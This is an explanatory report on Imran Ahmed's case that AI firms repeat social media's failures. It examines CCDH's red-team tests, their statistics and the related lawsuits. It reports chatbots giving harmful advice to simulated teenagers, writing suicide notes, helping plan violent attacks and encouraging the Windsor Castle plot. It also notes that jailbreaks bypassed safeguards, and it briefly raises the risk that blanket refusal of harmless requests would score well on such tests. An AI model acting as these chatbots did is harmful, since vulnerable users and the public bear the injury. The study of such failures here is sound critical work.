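# Imran Ahmed's argument that generative AI repeats social media's failures

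## What does Imran Ahmed say about AI companies?

Imran Ahmed is a British campaigner who founded and runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit with offices in London and Washington that investigates online platforms. Since 2023 he has argued that the companies behind generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) are repeating the failures of social media. He says they release products quickly, test them too little and leave everyone else to deal with the damage. Before CCDH he worked for Britain's Labour Party, including as an adviser to the senior MP Hilary Benn. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Queen assassin case exposes ‘fundamental flaws’ in AI*, he started the group because of antisemitism on the political left, disinformation around the 2016 EU referendum, and the murder that year of his colleague, the MP Jo Cox.

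The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) first campaigned for advertisers to drop websites that it accused of publishing fake news and antisemitism. During the pandemic it turned to vaccine misinformation, and in 2021 it named twelve people it held responsible for 65% of anti-vaccine content on social media. Facebook replied that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content on its site. CCDH's figure counts anti-vaccine content, while Facebook's counts views of any content about vaccines. CCDH began targeting AI in 2023, and its mission statement now names "social media and AI companies" together.

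Sources disagree about when CCDH began. The biography on the Skoll Foundation's *Imran Ahmed* page gives 2016, and the Jersey Evening Post gives September 2019. Companies House's *CENTER FOR COUNTERING DIGITAL HATE LTD* shows that the company was legally formed on 19 October 2018 as Brixton Endeavours Limited and took the CCDH name on 30 August 2019. CCDH may now be changing its name again, apparently without a formal announcement. An October 2026 event page, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *"Homework Helper" Gone Wrong*, lists Ahmed as head of the "Center for Countering Digital Harm", though the page's title still has "Hate". The December appeal reprinted in Newsroom America's *Center for Countering Digital Harm Thanks Supporters and Sets Sights on 2027* (2026) also uses "Harm".

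### The 2023 statements

Ahmed made much of his case in August 2023, in his introduction to a report on eating disorders from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH's researchers had asked six popular chatbots and image generators for content such as extreme diets and pictures glorifying thinness. Ahmed wrote that companies had released "untested, unsafe" models and that harm was the inevitable result. He argued that although most people agree companies should test products rigorously before release, AI companies are under heavy competitive pressure to release quickly, and no regulator or elected body holds that pressure in check. "AI, like social media before it, is a completely ungoverned space", he wrote, and its owners have no legal liability for the harm their products do.

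His remedy was safety by design, which means finding and reducing a product's likely harms before release. CCDH put it more strictly, writing that products should be "safe for the public prior to launch". If "safe" means that a chatbot never gives a harmful answer, no company could promise it, because nobody can test every possible request in advance. The demand is much more reasonable if it means serious testing and repair before release. CCDH had drawn up the principle in 2022 as part of a framework for regulating social media, and the eating disorder report applied the same framework to AI, so the comparison between the two industries was there from the start.

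Some of the language in that introduction goes further than the report could support. CCDH had tested how the products responded to requests for harmful content, but had not examined what testing the companies did before launch, so "untested" was an inference. One of the chatbots, Snapchat's My AI, gave no harmful answers to plain requests, though it failed when researchers used tricks to get around its safeguards (the training, filters and rules meant to stop such answers). That result counts against "untested" as a description of the whole industry. It also supports Ahmed's argument, since competitors could have built the safeguards that Snapchat did.

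A criminal case gave Ahmed a starker example in October 2023. Jaswant Singh Chail had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. He had discussed the plan with Sarai, an AI companion (a chatbot made to act as a friend or partner), whose messages encouraged him. Chail admitted a treason offence, making a threat to kill and possessing the weapon, and the judge jailed him for nine years with a further five on extended licence.

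Ahmed told the PA news agency, in an interview carried by the Jersey Evening Post, that AI had "two fundamental flaws". The first, he said, was that companies had built it too fast and without safeguards, so it did not react as a person would. A person would tell a friend who talked of killing someone with a crossbow, or a child who asked for a 700-calorie diet, to think again. The second was its training data. Ahmed said a model is roughly the sum of what its makers put into it, and they had fed it "a diet of nonsense", so nobody should be surprised when it sounds like a "maladjusted 14-year-old". He also compared AI to a public schoolboy who knows nothing but speaks very confidently.

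The schoolboy joke described the chatbots of 2023 and is now out of date. Ahmed's complaint about safeguards doesn't depend on it, because a very capable model with poor safeguards is at least as worrying as an ignorant one.

It would be a stretch to say that the chatbot Sarai caused Chail's attack. The judge cited psychiatric evidence that Chail was vulnerable to the chatbot because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and the court heard that he believed an angel had appeared to him as Sarai. Sarai also steered him away from a suicide mission by telling him that his purpose was to live. Ahmed's narrower point, that a product on public sale encouraged a murder plan, still holds. The timing is a bigger problem for his argument. Chail entered the castle grounds almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the commercial race that followed cannot explain what Sarai's makers had failed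 to do.

Ahmed also drew the comparison with cars that has shaped his argument since. He said no manufacturer would release a car that exploded when the driver touched the pedal, yet social media and AI companies "have been able to get away with murder". He attributed the motto "move fast and break things" to both industries. It was an early Facebook slogan for releasing a product first and dealing with its harms later. The comparison with cars is exaggerated, since a chatbot gives harmless answers to most people most of the time. A car whose brakes fail on certain roads would be a closer match, but it would also be defective, and its maker would also expect to pay. Ahmed complained that society bore the whole cost of the harm, and he wanted the companies to have "some skin in the game".

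### The 2026 statements

By 2026 Ahmed was putting children at the centre of his argument. On 28 February he appeared on the podcast Offline with Jon Favreau. The episode notes, in Crooked Media's *The Big Tech Critic Trump Is Trying To Deport* (2026), describe a conversation about how the "things" that Silicon Valley breaks as it moves fast are "our own children". They also call Section 230 a cancer on democracy. This is the programme's wording and may not be his. Section 230 is the 1996 US law that shields websites from liability for content that users post (FIRE, *Section 230 co-author, Rep. Christopher Cox*). It is Ahmed's main explanation of how social media companies avoided liability for harm.

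Ahmed gave the fullest recent version of his argument on 8 April 2026, in a half-hour talk by video link at a University of Cambridge conference. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Disinformation Summit (2026)* lists the talk as "Countering hate". He was then a US resident fighting a State Department visa sanction in court. The Star's *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help, says activist* reports that he cited CCDH's tests, in which eight of ten chatbots were willing to help teenagers plan violence, and the case of a British woman whose son killed her, allegedly on a chatbot's instructions. He called for new laws to regulate AI.

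Foundation for Freedom Online's *CCDH Founder Admits Disinformation Researchers Are the Engine of Global Censorship* prints longer extracts from what is probably the same speech. The foundation, a campaign group that accuses CCDH of suppressing speech, published the extracts to attack them. In the extracts, Ahmed said that society had let private platforms shape public life and disclaim responsibility for it, and that laws such as Section 230 had turned this "moral immunity" into statute. He said the legal fiction that platforms are "passive pipes with no agency and no duty" was now collapsing. He pointed to a New Mexico jury that had ordered Meta to pay $375 million over harm to children, and to a Los Angeles jury that had found Meta and YouTube negligent the next day. Courts, he said, had begun to treat the companies as manufacturers, responsible for what their systems produce.

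In 2023, Ahmed described social media as "completely ungoverned", although within two months he was pointing to new regulation in the EU and Britain. By 2026 he was describing regulation "with teeth", fines and jury verdicts. If he is right about that, social media did eventually become accountable, and the lesson for AI concerns delay, because outside pressure worked only after years of harm to the public.

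### The argument in steps

Ahmed's case is scattered across interviews, speeches and report introductions. The reconstruction below draws on his statements between 2023 and 2026, with the order and numbering added for this report.

1. Social media companies launched their products to enormous numbers of people before making them safe.
2. The public bore the cost of the resulting harm, because the law largely spared the companies.
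3. The companies' voluntary promises to do better failed.
4. AI companies have the same incentives that social media companies had, and as little accountability.
5. Therefore AI companies will repeat the same failures, unless the law changes.

The first three premises are claims about the past, and Ahmed has spent his career at CCDH collecting evidence for them. Premise 4 extends the argument to AI and contains two claims, one of which could be true even if the other is false.

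The claim about incentives rests on the competitive pressure that Ahmed described in August 2023. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) repeats it more bluntly in its 2026 petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, arguing that the safeguards already exist but too many companies are "choosing speed and profit over safety". Ahmed also gives an example of an AI company's assurance that he thinks failed. According to CCDH's summary of his October 2026 testimony to New York City Council, reprinted in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI had called a new model safer, but CCDH's tests had found it worse. This example is enough to show that such assurances need checking, but not that AI companies' promises fail as a rule, which is premise 3's claim about social media.

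Ahmed's claim about accountability is shakier, at least as he put it in 2023, when he wrote that AI's owners had "no legal liability". The law was unsettled. Section 230 covers what users post, and a chatbot's answer is not obviously something a user posted. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the question in the US Supreme Court that year, during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. In the Lawfare podcast episode *Does Section 230 Protect ChatGPT*, the policy researcher Matt Perault, who had argued in print that the law would not protect AI-generated content, debated the point with Jess Miers of the industry group Chamber of Progress. Ahmed could fairly have made the weaker claim that no court had yet held AI's owners liable, which would still give a company some reason to release a product before dealing with its risks.

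Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a lack of accountability was a main cause of social media's failures. Ahmed clearly believes it was, and his demand for a change in the law makes little sense otherwise. But a history of harm followed by lawsuits doesn't show this by itself.

### The claim that AI is worse

Ahmed also thinks that AI can do a kind of damage that social media could not. "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one", he said at Cambridge. Social media amplifies harmful material that somebody else has made, whereas a chatbot generates the material itself and fits it to the person asking, in Ahmed's words "at the moment of greatest vulnerability". The Star reports him as saying that the system learns what a user fears, wants and is ashamed of, and responds in real time with no human judgement in between.

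The claim that AI companies are repeating social media's mistakes is separate from the claim that chatbots are more dangerous than social media feeds. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, or think chatbots are far more dangerous because of the technology, without believing that the companies behave as Facebook did. Ahmed has to show how companies act to support the first claim, but to support the second he would have to compare the harm done by chatbots with the harm done by feeds. A chatbot's failure rate in a test cannot provide that comparison.

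The claims are also in tension legally. The more a chatbot resembles an author, the harder it is for its maker to claim protection under a statute written for other people's posts. If Ahmed is right that AI generates harm where social media only passed it on, AI companies may be more exposed to lawsuits than social media companies were, and premise 4 is weaker than his argument requires.

### The 18-month forecast

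In his Cambridge lecture, Ahmed said it had taken a decade to learn that social media companies would not regulate themselves, and that there were now "perhaps 18 months" before the same lesson became undeniable for AI. Eighteen months from the lecture is about October 2027.

Ahmed did not say what would make the lesson undeniable, or to whom, so his forecast is hard to test. It also fits poorly with his remark in the same lecture that harm from chatbots may be harder to detect because the conversations are intimate. Researchers can't read private chats the way they can count public posts. If the harm is better hidden this time, the lesson would probably take longer to learn, unless the public and the courts now know what to look for.

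The lesson might show in lawsuits. Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon cited CCDH's research as they announced suits against the companies behind the chatbot Grok. This gives Ahmed some support, a little under eight months into his 18 months. But the suits may fail, and a case against one chatbot's makers is weak evidence about whether the rest of the industry can regulate itself.

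## What do CCDH's chatbot tests show, and how have the companies replied?

Ahmed's claim that AI companies release unsafe products rests mostly on CCDH's own tests. The method has changed little since 2023. Researchers write a list of requests that a chatbot should refuse or handle with care, send them, often while posing as a 13-year-old, and judge whether each answer is harmful. The share of answers they judge harmful, called the harmful response rate, depends on the list and the judges as well as the product.

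### The eating disorder test

For *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI) and three image generators (OpenAI's Dall-E, Midjourney and Stability AI's DreamStudio). Researchers gave each chatbot 20 requests, then repeated them with a jailbreak, wording that gets around a product's safeguards. They gave each image generator 20 requests without jailbreaks. CCDH judged 73 of the 180 results harmful, or 41%.

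That headline rate combines ordinary requests with jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Without the jailbreaks, the rate falls to 33 of 120, about 28%. On ordinary requests, Bard failed ten times out of 20, ChatGPT four times and My AI never, while the image generators ranged from two failures for Dall-E to 11 for DreamStudio. With jailbreaks, ChatGPT's failures rose from four to 20, but Bard's unexpectedly fell from ten to eight, so 20 requests are probably too few to rank products with similar scores.

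Of the chatbots' harmful answers, 94% came with a warning. CCDH still counted them as harmful, which seems right when the answer then explains how to do the dangerous thing.

CCDH was holding OpenAI and Snapchat to their own rules, which already prohibited content that promoted eating disorders. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, had earlier put the responsibility on users. The models of 2023 are obsolete, and the differences between products are now the most useful part of the result.

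### "Fake Friend"

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes two tests of ChatGPT running GPT-4o. In one, researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They spent up to two hours on each, working through 20 prepared prompts. In two of the three conversations, ChatGPT gave harmful advice within two minutes, and it later wrote suicide notes for the depressed girl. When it refused a request, the researchers could easily get it to answer by giving an excuse.

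In the other test, the researchers sent the same 60 prompts to ChatGPT's API (the interface other software uses to access the model), 20 times each. They labelled all 1,200 answers by hand, counting an answer as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. In all, the researchers classed 638 answers (53%) as harmful.

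Vilcarino (2025), writing in Education Week, mixed up the two tests and described the 1,200 answers as coming from the conversations with the invented teenagers. They came from the API, without a teenager's account, and only one of the 60 prompts gave an age. The 53% is therefore not the rate at which ChatGPT gave harmful answers to users registered as 13. The account conversations are better evidence of that, and in them ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, although the researchers could keep pressing after a refusal.

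The figure of 1,200 answers also makes the result look more precise than it is. CCDH found that 24 of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful answer in 20 attempts, so all 638 harmful answers came from the other 36, which produced one about 89% of the time. ChatGPT was fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, so the headline rate depends heavily on which prompts CCDH chose. If the 60 prompts are treated as a sample of everything a troubled teenager might ask, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, compared with about three for 1,200 independent answers.

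Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of CCDH's conversations with ChatGPT and found that it typically gave a warning and then a detailed, personal plan, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). MyNorthwest's *Tech Talk* reports that a Seattle radio newsroom ran its own test and confirmed some of CCDH's claims.

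OpenAI replied that it was working on ChatGPT's ability to recognise emotional distress, but, as MarketBeat notes, it did not directly address the findings.

### Was GPT-5 worse?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a day after "Fake Friend" came out, and presented it as safer. CCDH disputed this in *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published on 14 October according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, researchers sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), against 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

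This is the comparison behind Ahmed's testimony in New York that the newer model was worse. The counts give it only weak support. The exact rates are 52.5% and 43.3%, a gap of 9.2 points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.525 × 0.475 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 points. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side, from about −3 to +22 points. (Rounding the gap to ten points gives −3 to +23.) GPT-5 could have been much worse than GPT-4o, or slightly better.

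If both models received the same prompts, the samples were not independent, and comparing the answers prompt by prompt would be a better test. Only the prompts on which exactly one model failed can help show which is safer. Suppose GPT-5 failed on 13 prompts that GPT-4o handled safely, and the reverse happened on two. The net difference is 11, as CCDH found, and chance would rarely produce a split that lopsided. But a split of 36 to 25 also gives a net difference of 11, and it could easily be luck. A net difference of 11 passes the usual 5% test only if the models disagreed on no more than about 25 to 31 prompts, depending on the version of the test. Futurism lists several requests that GPT-5 met and GPT-4o refused, but without the cases that went the other way, the list is not enough to show which model is safer.

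CCDH reported a 53% rate for the older model, GPT-4o, in August and 43% in October. The October figure comes from a new, much smaller run, but CCDH has since mixed the two up. Kaun (2026), a set of slides by CCDH's head of public affairs, puts the 43% under the heading "Fake Friend". According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the notes of the briefing where Laura Kaun spoke, the retest used the same questions as "Fake Friend". If so, the 120 answers were probably 60 questions asked twice.

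Chance is a poor explanation for the ten-point drop. GPT-4o was so consistent in August that asking the same questions again should have moved its rate by about five points at most. Something else probably changed, perhaps the wording of the prompts, the version of GPT-4o or the judges' idea of harm. CCDH was right to rerun the old model alongside the new one. But its measure can apparently shift by ten points with no change in the model's name, which is as large as the gap it reported between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

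The other result is much firmer. GPT-5 offered to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, against 9% for GPT-4o. Quinn's headline applies the 99% to harmful chats, but the figure fits all 120 answers, because 119 of 120 rounds to 99% and no whole number out of the 63 harmful answers does. The gap between the models is far too large to be luck, so the product's behavior did change. CCDH described the change as trading safety for user retention. But whether a follow-up does harm depends on what it offers. In a separate CCDH test of GPT-5, one follow-up offered a more nourishing diet and another offered a list of warning signs for adults.

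GPT-5's design also makes its answers harder to score. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that the company now trains its model to be as helpful as safety allows when a user's intent is unclear, whereas it trained earlier models to refuse. A yes-or-no label treats a limited, cautious answer the same as full instructions. CCDH responds that GPT-5 often placed its warnings right beside the dangerous material, where they did little good. Scoring answers by severity would help settle the disagreement.

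OpenAI objected that CCDH had used the API and not the public version of ChatGPT, which it said had further safeguards, and that the results predated improvements in early October. CCDH's earlier work weakens the objection about the API. In "Fake Friend", the API gave harmful answers to 36 of the 60 prompts, fewer than the 45 in ChatGPT itself, though the comparison is rough because the researchers were persistent in the conversations. CCDH had also tried GPT-5 through an ordinary account, in the test already mentioned. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations in September 2025, from an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. The researchers, who again used an excuse in some cases, reported the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI and received one reply in two weeks.

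OpenAI's point about timing is better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that an update on 3 October reduced the number of answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about mental and emotional distress by 65–80%. If so, CCDH published its results 11 days after OpenAI had replaced the version CCDH tested. But the measure is OpenAI's own and does not obviously cover dieting or drugs. The Guardian's *Has OpenAI really made ChatGPT better for users with mental health problems?* reports that the updated model gave alarming answers to prompts that hinted at suicide. Nick Haber, an AI researcher at Stanford, told The Guardian that chatbots are too flexible for anyone to be sure an update will stop a behaviour completely.

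### "Killer Apps"

In March 2026 CCDH and CNN published a test of whether chatbots would help users plan violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and used ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Their 18 scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious sites and assassinations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says the prompts contained clues to the attacker's motives, such as racist or antisemitic ideas.

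Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Perplexity did so every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. This included information about weapons and building layouts. Only Claude and My AI refused in most cases, and only Claude regularly discouraged the user from an attack, in 76% of its responses.

"Eight in ten" is a count of products, so it does not mean that chatbots helped in 80% of conversations. The number of scenarios is also small. A rate of 97% is impossible with only 18 answers, so CCDH must have scored several answers per scenario, and those answers probably resemble each other. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, but still eyebrow-raising. That seems about right, since the sample is too small to rank the chatbots in the middle, but its small size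 can hardly explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

OpenAI called the study "flawed and misleading". The best argument for this criticism is that CCDH counted some answers as assistance even though they gave public information, such as a map or a shop's address, that nearly everyone requests for harmless reasons. CCDH did so because of what the supposed user had already revealed, which is fair where the user had made a violent purpose plain but much less so where the clue was faint. Reviewers could settle many of these cases by reading the transcripts without knowing which chatbot they were judging. But Claude mostly refused in the same scenarios, so at least some of the signs of danger were clear enough for a chatbot to act on.

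Google replied that the researchers had tested an older model. The finding therefore doesn't show whether a newer Gemini is safe. But the older model's failures still matter if the public could still use it, and a newer model isn't necessarily safer, as the argument over GPT-5 shows.

Of the companies, Meta came closest to accepting the result, saying it had made fixes. If the fixes work, CCDH's test did some good. Ahmed could fairly add that an outside group found the problem after Meta had released the product, which is the sequence he objects to. Only repeating the test would show how much has changed.

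### The Grok estimate

In 2026, CCDH estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had generated about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, according to Newsroom America. The estimate covers what Grok actually produced rather than how it responded to invented users or a list of test prompts, so it comes closest of all CCDH's AI research to measuring harm in real use.

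The totals alone do not show how CCDH sampled the images, or how it decided which were sexualised and which showed children. The count of images showing children is more sensitive to mistakes, because they make up less than 1% of the three million. Mistaking one adult in 200 for a child would add about 15,000 to that count, although a much lower count would still be very serious.

### The tests of late 2026

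CCDH examined ChatGPT again in November 2026 with "Safety Not Found", a test of OpenAI's child safety promises. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that 41% of responses to simulated child users were harmful, rising to 82% when researchers bypassed the safeguards with simple methods. ChatGPT also failed to alert parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis.

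The fall from 53% in "Fake Friend" to 41% would show progress only if both tests used the same prompts and scoring. The 2023 figure was also 41%, but it included jailbreaks and covered six products, so chatbots may have improved since then.

Independent tests support the finding about parents. Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. An earlier Common Sense Media assessment found that alerts often came over 24 hours late. Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)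 also reports that the chatbot still talked to teenagers like a friend. Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

The missing alerts are probably the hardest result in these tests for OpenAI to explain away. Two organisations found that parents didn't get the notifications OpenAI had promised, and that finding doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a harmful answer.

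### From failed safeguards to injured people

In the Associated Press' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens* (2025), Ahmed said of "Fake Friend", "We wanted to test the guardrails". Such tests can do that, because a single harmful answer to a simulated child proves that a safeguard can fail. If researchers can get the same answer repeatedly, the failure is not a rare accident.

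The number of real users harmed depends on how many people make such requests, how often the answers are harmful, and how often a harmful answer leads to an injury that would not otherwise have happened. CCDH measures only the second of these, and only for its own prompts. The same test result could therefore accompany very different numbers of injuries. With a million requests like those in "Fake Friend", and harmful answers to 53% of them, about five people would be hurt if one harmful answer in 100,000 led to an injury, and 530 if one in 1,000 did.

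Simulated users also differ from real ones. A researcher works through a whole list of prompts, whereas a teenager may ask one vague question and stop, or may talk to the same chatbot for months. The tests could therefore overstate or understate the danger. Much of the information is also available through a search engine, although a search engine will not write a personal suicide note. To find out what happens in practice, researchers would need data from real conversations, which the companies hold.

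### Is safer design feasible?

The tests are much better evidence for Ahmed's claim that companies could make safer products. My AI already outperformed its competitors on ordinary requests in 2023, and in 2026 Claude usually refused to help plan violence while Perplexity never refused. These differences make it harder for the companies to argue that nobody yet knew how to do better. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, reports a similar spread, with harmful-answer rates ranging from under 2% on the most resistant system to roughly two-thirds on the most permissive.

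In the slides, Kaun concludes from Claude's result that guardrails are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. The evidence supports the first conclusion if "guardrails" means safeguards that reduce failures, not ones that prevent them all. Claude did not discourage the would-be attacker in about a quarter of its responses, and My AI gave harmful answers to 12 of 20 requests in 2023 once researchers used jailbreaks. The second conclusion is about motive, and a test score cannot show whether a company chose not to build good safeguards or tried and did it badly.

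The scores also don't show how often the chatbots refuse harmless requests. "Killer Apps" tested whether chatbots would help plan violence, so a chatbot that refused every request would have scored best despite being useless. CCDH could check for this by giving the same ten chatbots a matching set of innocent requests, such as a student's questions about school security or a novelist's about an assassination. If Claude helped with those and still refused the would-be attackers, Anthropic's competitors would find it very hard to argue that safer design is impractical.

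## What changes does Ahmed want in design and law?

Ahmed wants governments to make unsafe chatbots expensive, since he doesn't expect companies to build safer ones merely because they can. He proposes safety by design, transparency, accountability to a regulator, and shared responsibility for the cost of harm. He set out this proposal twice in the autumn of 2023, for social media in a speech on 29 September and for AI in the PA interview about the Windsor Castle case.

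### Four linked demands

In the speech *CCDH's CEO Imran Ahmed at the 2023 Eradicate Hate Global Summit* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2023), Ahmed first called for transparency about how companies enforce their rules, how their algorithms choose what people see, and how advertising distorts the result. He blamed ill-informed questions at US congressional hearings partly on politicians' lack of information. With more transparency, a democratic body could hold companies to account, and those that failed would have to pay, so that the public no longer bore the whole cost. He said these changes would create "a culture of safety by design".

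Ahmed told PA that "you cannot have the fines unless they're accountable to a body", according to the Jersey Evening Post, and added that real accountability needs transparency. Ideally, companies would deal with safety at the design stage and the regulator would never have to fine anyone.

The reasoning is sound, because a regulator without information cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, and a company that discloses its failures but pays nothing for them may put up with the bad headlines. But courts can do part of the job without a regulator, by ordering a company to hand over internal documents and compensate the people it has hurt. In the US, social media companies have come under pressure largely in this way.

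Ahmed's list of disclosures suits social media better than AI, since a chatbot has no feed of other people's posts to rank. The nearest equivalents would be the results of pre-release tests, records of serious failures, and data on real conversations. In *The antidote to online hate and disinformation*, an interview for the San Diego broadcaster KPBS, Sharma quotes Ahmed asking for independent researchers to have access to platforms' raw data, because companies should not grade their "own homework". He was talking about X, but a chatbot's raw data would include things users have told nobody else, so researchers would need much stricter privacy controls than for public posts.

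### How safe is safe enough?

Ahmed is specific about penalties. In the speech he cited powers in Britain and the EU to fine companies up to 10% of their revenue, though 10% is the British limit and the limit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is 6%. He is much vaguer about the standard a company must meet to avoid a fine. In its 2026 petition, the Center for Countering Digital Hate asks AI companies to "put public safety first", a standard any of them would say they already meet.

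Ahmed has also used "safety by design" in two ways. In CCDH's eating disorder report it was a condition of release, but in the speech it was a habit companies would develop once they had to pay for harm. A condition of release requires somebody to define in advance how safe a chatbot has to be. If safety by design is a habit, regulators and courts can work out the standard case by case, but only after people have been hurt, which is Ahmed's complaint about social media.

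Product liability law, which lets people sue the makers of defective products, can define "safe" without requiring perfection. In many US states, an injured person can show that a design was defective by pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Ahmed's comparison with cars leads naturally to this test. Under it, CCDH's comparisons between chatbots would be more useful than its headline rates, because Claude's refusals in "Killer Apps" suggest that a safer design was available to Perplexity. Perplexity could still argue that the safer design would have made its product less useful.

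Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has made a proposal closer to Ahmed's condition of release. She wants companies to ensure that AI products are safe before release and to recall them if they are not, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026). An imperfect test before launch would be easier to accept if a regulator could withdraw a model whose failures appeared later.

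### Section 230 and the chatbot as author

Ahmed calls Section 230 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for social media companies. In the speech, he said it exempts them from negligence law, which applies to all other US companies. He said Congress passed it in 1996 with bulletin boards and newspaper comment sections in mind, and that it now protects companies that know dangerous people are using their services and do nothing.

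Section 230 covers what users post, so it may not protect the answers that a chatbot writes itself. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, explains that the immunity often survives when an AI product pulls quotations or snippets from other sources, as a search engine does. A new answer tailored to the user's request looks "far more like authored speech". One conversation could therefore contain both a protected quotation from a website and unprotected advice about what to do with it.

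The argument for immunity relies on rulings that protect algorithms which sort users' material neutrally. An AI company could say that its model also just processes whatever the user types. Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer who described this argument to Nolan, thinks the text of the statute weighs against immunity. That seems right, because when a teenager asks a chatbot for a suicide note, the chatbot writes the note.

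Nolan found no ruling on the question as of October 2025. Congress had not settled it either. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it.

### The AI injury lawsuits

An early test was a lawsuit by the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech, and did not plead Section 230. The National Law Review reports that the court was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The court treated the chatbot as a product because the family's claims focused on specific design features, according to another article in the same publication. The ruling is encouraging for other families, but there was no verdict because Character.AI later settled.

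The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 suits, including *Raine*, so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the proceeding.

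In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges, among other things, that a gunman sought ChatGPT's advice before killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also say it rushed from one model to the next with too little testing, which is very close to Ahmed's charge. Section 230 should matter little to the main accusation, because a company's advertising is its own speech.

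OpenAI's defences suggest that the rules on causation and duty of care are probably bigger obstacles than Section 230 for people suing over chatbots. In *Raine*, the company disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. In a private federal suit over the Florida shooting, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the California cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", which could defeat product liability claims if the judge agrees, though people can also sue a service for negligence. Ahmed's legal remedy was designed for social media, and repealing Section 230 would remove none of these defences.

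### Do the social media cases change his claim?

Ahmed overstated social media companies' legal protection when he told KPBS in late 2025, "You can't sue a social media company if they harm you or your kids". Prospect, a British magazine, traces the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube to a court defeat in November 2025, when the platforms lost what they had regarded as absolute protection.

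The plaintiff in that case, a 20-year-old woman, won $6 million by challenging features such as autoplay rather than users' posts. The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused a new trial in June, ruling that Section 230 does not address a company's design choices (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026)). Both companies have since appealed (Huamani's *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn’t a social media platform* (2026)). If they win, Ahmed's old description will look much more accurate.

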